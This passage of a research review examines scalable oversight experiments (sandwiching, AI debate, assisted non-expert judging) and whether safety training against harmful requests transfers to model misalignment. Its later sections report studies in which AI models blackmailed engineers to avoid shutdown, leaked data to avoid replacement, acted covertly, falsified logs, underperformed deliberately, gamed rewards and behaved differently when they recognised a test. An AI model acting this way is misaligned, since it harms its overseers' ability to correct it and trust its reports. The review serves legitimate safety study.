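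Fable 5 was the best of the AI models, at 60%, narrowly better than chance. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but it put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric in its instructions discouraged this. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, some models relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The biology filters that reacted to alarming words made a similar mistake.

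Several of the models that did no better than chance, including Opus 5 and Kimi K3, came out after Fable 5. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few points between models mean little, but newer models were evidently not reliably better at this task. A low score doesn't prove that a model's judgement is bad, because the benchmark measures agreement with researchers. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

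## Can non-experts with AI help judge as well as experts?

The ten researchers who scored safety proposals for *TASTE* had no way to find out whose preferences were right. Virology is easier because some people know far more than an ordinary reviewer and can often test what they believe. Researchers can use these experts' answers as a hidden answer key, give non-experts some form of AI help, and see how many questions they get right. A method that works in this setting might also work where nobody can mark the results, which is the strongest reason to think that expert-judged subjects are useful for learning to oversee AI.

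### How sandwiching works

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the kind of experiment researchers now call sandwiching. Cotra's example was GPT-3, then a leading language model. It had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote what a random internet user might write. People without medical training would struggle to get its best advice, or to tell whether they had gotten it.

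Cotra suggested practising on tasks where the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. For instance, people who can't code might try to get good short programs out of a model, and software engineers would provide the standard to match. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts do well and non-experts do badly, and that the model could do better than the non-experts if someone drew out its full ability.
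2. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model. They may question it, retrain it or make two copies argue, but they may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the results are good.
4. Only then do experts mark the work.
5. The researchers change the method and start again.

The aim is a method dependable enough that the non-experts get it right the first time, with no experts to correct them. Researchers can measure progress by the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the help closes:

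share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

If non-experts score 35% alone and 50% with help, and experts score 65%, the share of the gap closed is (50 − 35) / (65 − 35) = 15/30, or one half. A share of 1 means the assisted non-experts matched the experts, and a negative share means the help lowered the non-experts' scores.

This share is sensitive to small errors when experts score only slightly better than non-experts. A 3-point error in the assisted score changes the share by a tenth when the gap is 30 points, but by a half when the gap is 6 points. This is a problem for any dual-use question on which experts disagree, because an expert who often disagrees with the answer key won't score far above a layperson.

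The formula also ignores how well the model does by itself. Suppose the model in the example scores 55% alone. Non-experts who copied its every answer would close two-thirds of the gap, so those who scored 50% did worse than if they had just copied the model. For the same reason, switching to a better model can raise the share of the gap closed without any improvement in oversight. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in many safety benchmarks, where gains in general ability can be mistaken for progress on safety. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of how well chatbots satisfy people, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability.

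Cotra thinks a method that works in a sandwiching experiment has a good chance of still working when no expert can check the results, provided that the experts' knowledge hasn't leaked into the tools and that similar tools work in several fields. A reader who commented on Cotra's post was less hopeful. The reader pointed out that business owners have been hiring lawyers for centuries, and an owner who knows the law still usually gets a better contract than one who doesn't.

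### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues simplified the procedure for their own experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. The other used questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. The time limit was a simple way to put competent readers in the position of non-experts.

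On the exam questions, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model scored at most 66% by itself. On the story questions, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. If we take the expert scores to be 90% on the exams and 93.5% on the stories, the model's help closed 55% and 63% of the gap between unaided participants and experts.

Some of the participants' techniques actually checked the model's answers. They asked the model for a quotation supporting its answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. On the exam questions, they asked for definitions before mentioning the question, or asked about each option separately, restarting the chat each time, so that contradictions would show.

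The experiment was tiny, though, and its design made success easier in several ways. Five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which techniques worked. An overseer of an advanced AI would not have that feedback. The expert score for the exams was an estimate of what a committee of specialists might achieve. Participants also accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

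In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a harder test designed with oversight experiments in mind. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 scored 39%, between the non-experts and the specialists.

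GPQA has two limitations as practice for dual-use work. Leading models have since overtaken the specialists, so they no longer rank between non-experts and specialists. The questions also have one correct answer each, and are about what is true rather than what would help somebody do harm. A non-expert who did well on GPQA with AI help would show that they can get the science right, which is only the first part of judging a dual-use request.

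### Letting two models argue

A non-expert who can't check an answer may still be able to follow an argument about it. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. For example, if one copy argued that a laboratory tip was already in every textbook, the other could challenge it to name the page.

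In the earlier experiments reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate worked best when the debaters could read a document that the judge couldn't see. Without such a document, judges who heard a debate did not consistently outperform judges who answered directly. This is discouraging for dual-use questions, because much of what a virologist knows about why experiments fail isn't written in any document that debaters could quote.

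In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against the scientific literature. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a series of claims, some after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and some after "consultancy", in which a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time.

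Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. If we treat the experts' labels as 100% accurate, debate closed about 19% of the gap between the judges' initial accuracy and the experts'. Debate also helped judges keep correct beliefs, whereas only 49% stuck with a correct answer after a consultant argued against it.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people and several formats. The questions covered ten scientific developments that most people know little about, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. One set of questions was about whether scientists see mirror life as a safety risk, which is about as close to biosecurity as any of these experiments comes. Each participant answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5,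 and answered again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the judges began below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and anything that unsettled them would have moved them towards 50%. Comparing the final scores is fairer, but the nine-point difference between them could easily be chance, since the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people.

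Pooling people's judgements improved accuracy more. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A company could use judges' confidence to decide which cases to send to an expert, although even the confident judges were wrong about a quarter of the time.

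The results for AI judges were worse, which matters because companies already use models to grade most of their safety data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. One small open model, Gemma 3, fell from 72% to 48%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy. Using different models as judges mattered more. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, but did not improve panels made up of copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

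### An assistant that is usually right

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because real assistants aren't wrong half the time. People who use a good chatbot know that it is usually right, and the danger is that they stop checking. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies designed around this problem. In both, the AI's initial answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

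In the first study, 192 people answered two-option questions about medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, then discussed it with the model and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, a sort of one-round debate.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's initial answers. The arguments for both sides made no significant difference overall. The table compares this result with those of the earlier experiment. The last column gives the share of the gap that participants would have closed by copying the model.

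| Experiment | Alone | With AI help | Model alone | Expert score or answer key | Gap closed | Closed by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2% | 75.4% | 65.6% | 90.0% | 55% | 26% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 48.6% | 76.8% | 66.9% | 93.5% | 63% | 41% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 71% | 75% | 100% | 36% | 44% |

People improved on the model's answers in one experiment and made them worse in the other. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues went back to the earlier data and found that on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This approach works well as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but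 it stops working as models improve.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since people may also have chatted for longer about harder questions. But the explanation fits the first study, where the questions were too specialised for most participants to know the answers.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which the same AI had written to help them check its answer. Experts confirmed that, where the AI was wrong, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

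The list didn't help, since people who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. More worryingly, online research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who looks up a fluent but wrong answer will usually find that most of its details are true.

These studies are a serious warning about simple forms of help, but overall accuracy isn't the best measure of an overseer. If a model is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every answer scores 75% and catches no mistakes. A reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes but wrongly overrules 15% of the correct answers scores 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 74%. The second reviewer is slightly less accurate but would be far more useful if the mistakes were dangerous.

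By this standard, showing people arguments for both sides, as in the first study, looks more promising. People who read them did better on the questions the model had got wrong and did not do significantly worse overall. The finding was exploratory and needs repeating.

How people caught mistakes is less reassuring. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model was wrong at first. In 20 of them, the model simply changed its answer to the right one. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several attempts, or both. Looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong, or one that is good at deceiving people.

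### Asking for small decisions

Another approach spares the non-expert from judging a long, complicated output. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried this with website planning. Someone who wants a recipe-sharing site may not know how to specify it, and can't easily check a long technical plan. Their system splits the plan into a tree of small topics and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system uses the answers to revise the remaining questions, then writes the plan.

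Zhou and colleagues scored each plan by the share of the user's requirements that it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their method scored 0.554, compared with 0.359 for ordinary conversation, a relative gain of 54%. The gain was smaller with the other two models they tested, at 33% for GPT-5 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Gemini figure also overstates the method's benefit, because ordinary conversation scored lower than letting Gemini write the plan without asking anything (0.464).

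Another AI model played most of the users in these tests, and a model did most of the marking, although Zhou and colleagues also ran the method with some real people. The bigger problem with using it for dual-use requests is that website users already know what they want and only need help expressing it, whereas a lay reviewer of a virology answer lacks the relevant knowledge. When asked whether particular steps would remove real obstacles, the reviewer would have to keep answering that they don't know.

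Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar doubt about every method that splits a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces will still call for judgement, and experts may disagree about those too. Such a method is useful only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. Someone also has to combine the separate judgements, which is difficult when the same mistaken assumption may affect several of them.

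### Nobody has tried this on dual-use labels

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which non-experts judged safety or dual-use requests with AI help and experts then marked their judgments. Some projects include parts of such a trial. For *OpenSafeIntent*, four computer science undergraduates checked, among other things, whether each dual-use prompt could plausibly have both harmless and malicious uses. They can confirm that a prompt makes sense, but their verdicts can't serve as an expert answer key for biology or chemistry.

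*MetaHarm* (2025) comes closer to answering this question. Crowdworkers, GPT-4-Turbo and "domain experts" all labelled the same 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The crowdworkers and the model worked separately, so the labels can't show whether people judge better with a model's help. The experts were ten communication and media students trained to apply a list of harms, and they needed far less expertise than a virologist needs to judge whether a protocol would work.

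A proper trial is quite feasible. Dual-use requests are an obvious candidate for the expert-marked experiments that Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed in May 2026. Researchers could collect a few hundred chatbot answers about biology, leaving out the most hazardous, and have several specialists score them independently. Lay reviewers would then score the same answers alone, with a chatbot, and after a debate. The researchers should also record how the chatbot would have judged the answers by itself, and how often the reviewers caught its mistakes.

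The choice of question would matter a great deal. The doctoral candidates who rated answers for Li and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether someone could carry out the instructions, but much less on overall harm. Expert ratings would therefore give a usable answer key for whether someone could carry out the instructions. They would be a less reliable key for overall harm, because a lay reviewer who disagreed with one expert might agree with another.

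Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research that scientists completed after a model's training data ends. The results are known but the model can't have memorised them, so the answer key doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. They also propose an experiment in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. This would test reviewers against an author who is trying to fool them, which most experiments so far have not done. Debate experiments are a partial exception, because one side always has to defend the wrong answer.

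### Does the help that makes a novice dangerous make an overseer competent?

Uplift trials have much the same design as sandwiching experiments. Both compare novices working with AI to novices working without it, and some also include experts. Oversight researchers hope that AI closes much of the gap between novices and experts, and biosecurity researchers hope it doesn't. The parallel between the two kinds of study is our own. If it holds, AI help that lets a novice do an expert's work might also let a non-expert check that work, and every uplift trial would also be evidence about oversight.

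In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI help closed (27.7 − 5.1) / (22.2 − 5.1) = 132% of the gap between novices and experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 150% on the test about human pathogens. A share above 100% means that the assisted novices outscored the experts. The answer key can still be sound, because the specialists who wrote and reviewed the questions had more time than the experts who took the test.

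These tests also resemble judging, because each virology question presents several statements and the test-taker has to mark all the true ones. For illustration, if every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, a novice who judged each statement correctly 77% of the time would get the whole question right 0.77⁵ ≈ 27% of the time, about what the novices with AI achieved. Under the same assumptions, novices without AI would judge about 55% of statements correctly, barely better than guessing, and experts about 74%.

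But passing such a test doesn't show that someone can oversee a model, because a novice can pass by copying the model's correct answers without checking them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About 83% of novices with AI tried to verify its output, but they still often scored below the models alone.

The novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found the questions online, which makes the result less encouraging and led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on that test early.

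An attacker can also tolerate more error than a reviewer can. A novice attacker who is right a quarter of the time may be able to try again until something works, but a reviewer with that accuracy is useless. Even a reviewer who is right three-quarters of the time would let through much that an expert would stop. AI help that should worry a biosecurity researcher may therefore still be far too little to make a non-expert a reliable overseer.

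In other ways judging should be easier. A reviewer doesn't need steady hands or healthy cell cultures, so the weak results Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory don't show that AI would be equally poor at helping people review advice. But the novices in their trial often didn't notice when the models gave them bad advice, which is a failure of judgement.

Researchers could test the parallel directly by showing the trial's transcripts to new groups of non-experts, with and without help from a second model, and counting how many of the mistakes each group catches. The transcripts suit this test because Rodriguez and colleagues have already traced some of the failures to particular pieces of wrong advice.

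## Have methods built for content policy worked against misalignment?

Developers built some training methods to stop models from helping harmful users, and have since tried them on misbehaviour by the models themselves. In the best-documented case, covert behaviour in tests fell by about 97%, though some of that drop may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. The difficulty of judging dual-use requests also had little to do with how these methods were developed.

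### Constitutional AI as a test bed

*Constitutional AI* (2022) was partly an experiment in oversight. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues expected models to match or outperform people at more and more tasks, and wanted to know whether AI feedback could help supervise them. They tested this on harmlessness, which developers typically taught with tens of thousands of human ratings.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers requests that crowdworkers wrote to draw out harmful content. It criticises each answer using a written principle and rewrites it, sometimes repeatedly. Developers then train a model to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, this new model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use those choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. People still rated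 helpfulness, but the only guidance they gave on harm was about ten principles and a few worked examples.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human ratings of harm. It was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and it explained its objections instead of evading the question. The crowdworkers may have preferred it partly because they were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

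The experiment showed that AI feedback can replace human ratings on a task people can check. In one published example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, which almost any reviewer would recognise as harmful. Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision might extend to more powerful systems if the supervising model's capabilities kept up with those of the model it supervised and it stayed aligned with human aims. We can't tell from requests like the wifi one whether either condition would hold.

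Anthropic has since used written principles in other safety work, including its constitutional classifiers. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to apply the method to something closer to misalignment. They targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They wrote four principles for each trait, had a model choose between pairs of answers, and trained a reward model on its choices.

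That reward model was better than earlier ones at rejecting statements that expressed the traits. Another reward model, trained on little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity, did almost as well, and an assistant trained with it expressed much less desire for power. But these tests measured what models said, such as whether they agreed that they ought to shape politics to serve their goals. Kundu and colleagues avoided assuming that the models had desires. A model that has learned to say it doesn't want power might still take extra permissions when a task allows it.

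### From refusals to scheming

In constitutional AI, developers use written principles to produce training labels, and the model being trained has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to fix this by teaching the model the text of the safety policy. The method relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

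1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt and have the model answer requests, so that its chain of thought refers to the policy. A reward model that can also see the policy filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers. The model learns to recall the policy without being shown it.
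4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning further, again with a reward model that has the policy.

With this method, nobody has to label the answers by hand. OpenAI trained o1 this way, and o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that sound alarming.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied the same method to scheming. The main change was to replace OpenAI's safety policy, which covered which user requests models should refuse, with a specification for the model's own conduct. The specification's first rule banned covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules required the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The specification also ruled out excuses such as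 serving the greater good.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports results for experimental versions of o3 and o4-mini. The researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments.

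| Test | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 45% |

The reductions in the first two rows are impressive because the models had not trained on these tests. The last row is less encouraging because deception still occurred in about one in seven conversations, and these resemble real ChatGPT use more closely than the other tests do. In such conversations, a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI measured deception differently for this row, so the sizes of the reductions aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

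Some of the remaining covert actions were serious. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the trained models sometimes badly misquoted the specification or made up principles that justified what they were doing. It also quotes Apollo's conclusion that the method as studied is "not sufficient for future models".

### Did the models stop scheming or notice the test?

Training against covert behaviour could make a model honest or make it better at hiding, and the two look the same from the outside. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely, and an honest model would pass the tests with 95% probability and one that had learned to hide with 90%. A pass then raises the probability of honesty from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%. For o3, skilled concealment seems less likely than this example assumes, because researchers could often read its intentions in its chain of thought. Such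 concealment would be a more realistic worry with a stronger model.

Models' awareness of being tested is a more immediate problem. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the chain of thought, and decreased when they added such remarks. The anti-scheming training also increased this awareness, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

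Models probably don't express awareness of being tested often enough to explain the whole drop in covert actions. If o3 initially recognised a test in 20% of runs and never acted covertly in those, its rate in the other runs would have been 13% / 0.8 = 16.25%. For awareness alone to cut the overall rate to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise the test in 1 − 0.4/16.25 ≈ 97.5% of runs. However, models may recognise a test without writing that down.

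OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, follows this up by tracing how often o3 reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of the scenario. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training that was meant only to improve its abilities and gave it no practice on alignment tests.

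They then compared a late version from that stage with OpenAI's released o3, which had been through ordinary safety training but not anti-scheming training. The effects varied a lot between tests. In a test where a model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. This could mean that the model had become honest or that it had stopped putting such thoughts into words, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on how to tell which. In another test, where a model loses some of its abilities if it scores high, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about oversight more than doubled.

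The ambiguity remains with newer models. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that its alignment was being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate might mean the newer model is less aware of the tests, or only that its awareness is harder to see.

### What later experiments found

The closest thing to an outside replication comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models that anyone can download. Each played a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and can do something harmful to try to prevent this, such as leaking confidential data. Training based on the imitation stage of deliberative alignment reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 48% in one model and from 54% to 14% in the other.

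Adding an earlier stage of training on many synthetic documents about the specification lowered the rates to 5% and 7%. The comparison isn't quite fair to deliberative alignment, because the experiment left out its reinforcement learning. With much more training data, the imitation stage alone also brought one model's rate close to zero.

Anthropic's experience is better evidence on whether teaching a model to refuse users also teaches it to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of those models' harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. That had been good enough for chatbots, but the paper concludes that it was not enough for models acting as agents, which fell back on habits from earlier training, some perhaps learned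 from science fiction about rogue AIs.

Kutasov and colleagues then kept the harmful user requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were no use for the requests. Even so, models trained on the altered versions improved faster on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. This is the most direct transfer from content policy to misalignment in published work, though they describe the improvement as small.

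Training on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples included reasons. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, in scenarios much like the tests, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding thoughtful ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well.

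Later training can undo some of this. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small OpenAI model a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through the same training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82%. The model with the constitution had reached 60% by then, and ended at about the same rate as the original.

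The constitution did change the model's explanations. 92% of its harmful answers included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. The anti-scheming models that made up principles did something similar.

Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded bad behaviour, which a developer would try to avoid. According to them, the original anti-scheming study found that the effect of its training weakened only slightly under further training on ordinary abilities. But developers sometimes reward misbehaviour by accident, for example when a model learns to pass a coding test without solving the problem.

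Misbehaviour of this kind is still common in some widely used models. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 scenarios and found average misbehaviour rates of 36.3% for Grok 4.20 and 33.1% for the older DeepSeek-R1, with fairly low rates for OpenAI's models. Rates were close to zero when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor an opportunity to misbehave. Because the companies' training methods differ in many ways, we can't infer from the ranking how much deliberative alignment contributed.

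### Did any of this come from dual-use work?

None of these methods needed an expert to work out how much an answer would help an attacker. Crowdworkers wrote the requests for constitutional AI. OpenAI's main example of deliberative alignment is a request, written in a simple code, for payment methods the police can't trace. A reviewer might need help with the code, but could then easily apply the policy. Some requests in later work may have concerned biology or chemistry, but the methods would have worked the same way without them.

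Covert actions in the anti-scheming tests are also fairly easy to identify, because the researchers design each scenario and know what the model is concealing. They can check, for example, whether a log matches the readings. A closer parallel to a hard dual-use request would be AI-written research that experts disagree about, some thinking it misleading and others not. These results also don't involve constitutional classifiers or safe completions, the two methods that companies designed most with dual-use material in mind.

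The study closest to an expert subject involves medicine. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The model beat one with the same amount of training on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training only on conversations about health still improved the model's results on tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

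The researchers also trained the model without any of the health and science conversations, and it still did better on health tests marked against doctors' criteria. This suggests that the traits mattered more than the subject, so the results don't show that skill in a difficult field carries over to alignment. The conversations also didn't train the model to judge dual-use requests.

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that content policy and alignment share tools but not insight. An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues illustrates this. They trained two models on the same examples of cheese preferences. One had first read documents that justified the preferences by affordability, and it went on to favour cheaper options in art and transport. The other had first read documents that justified them by loyalty to America, and it went on to favour pro-American political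 positions. The same method also reduced harmful actions by email agents, but that doesn't mean knowledge of cheese helps people oversee AI.

The sceptic seems right about judging outputs. A method for teaching a model a written rule doesn't help anyone decide what the rule should be or whether a difficult case breaks it. But besides tools, content policy gave developers an enormous number of cases in which to see how rules fail. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to excuse harmful actions. In one model, explaining the reasons behind the rules cut this from 20% of cases to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. This finding is useful for training models, but it doesn't make a reviewer better at assessing an AI-written safety argument.

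### Proving that a proxy works

All these methods train a model on tasks people can check, in the hope that it will behave well on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues call the checkable task a training proxy and the other the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and a model that learned to predict test results might understand honesty well enough to design the experiment. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the model learns to predict flawed results.

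To find out whether training on the proxy worked, someone has to check the true task or predict how the training will generalise. If people could reliably check the true task, they would hardly need the proxy, except perhaps to save money.

Training can seem to succeed when it has only improved scores on a misleading proxy. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios much like their blackmail tests, the models did better on those tests but not on a broader set of automated audits. They discovered this only because they had the audits. They considered such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The audits are also a proxy, and a developer eventually runs out of better tests to compare with.

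One response is to accept imperfect proxies and keep replacing them. Leike argued for this while working at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. On this view, a measure only has to be good enough to guide improvements until researchers find a better one. The argument depends on people being able to recognise good research, and Leike's evidence includes an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

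That figure is less impressive after correcting for chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.39. Leike also warned that success with today's models, the easy version of the problem, doesn't guarantee success with models smarter than people.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend recently completed research for oversight experiments, and suggest also using it to compare proxies. Models would be trained on several proxies, then tested on the questions that research settled to see which proxies lead to good judgement. Older models would be useful because more research has appeared since their training data ended. The comparison would measure generalisation directly, on questions that were once as unclear as the ones alignment researchers face now.

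Such a test can only use questions that somebody has managed to settle, and the alignment questions that matter most may be ones nobody can settle. A model that judged the settled questions well might also behave differently when its answer affected its own future, as o3 did when a high score would make it lose some of its abilities.

The remaining option is a theory that predicts how training will generalise, so that nobody has to check the true task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) is an early step towards one. It studies how models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, start misbehaving in unrelated conversations, and measures how far each new prompt is from the training prompts in the model's internal representation. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved more on closer prompts. With three other training sets, the closer prompts also tended to be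 more open-ended, which makes it harder to say that distance was the cause.

Distance might also explain a negative result from OpenAI. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In realistic chats and agent tasks, the difference mostly disappeared, and the second model did better on one benchmark.

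Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though this material looked nothing like the test. The improvements from such documents also lasted through later training. The two teams used different models and documents, and OpenAI left out safety training, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Explaining the reasons for rules has also had mixed results. It helped Li and colleagues' models but made little difference in Khursheed's experiments once training rewarded breaking the rules. Researchers can suggest explanations for these differences afterward, but a developer could rely on a theory instead of a check only if the theory predicted such differences in advance.
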